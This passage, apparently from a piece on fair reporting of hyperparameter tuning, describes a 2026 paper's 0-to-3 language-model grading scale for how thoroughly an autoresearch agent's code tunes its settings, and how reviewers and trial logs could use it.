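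The code itself is better evidence. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) uses a language model to grade the tuning in an agent's code from 0 to 3. Code with fixed settings gets 0. A grade of 3 requires a search over several hyperparameters with at least ten iterations, proper validation, and a final run with the best settings. A reviewer could apply this scale separately to the new method and each baseline. If the agent logs every trial, the authors can fill in most of the disclosure table from the log.
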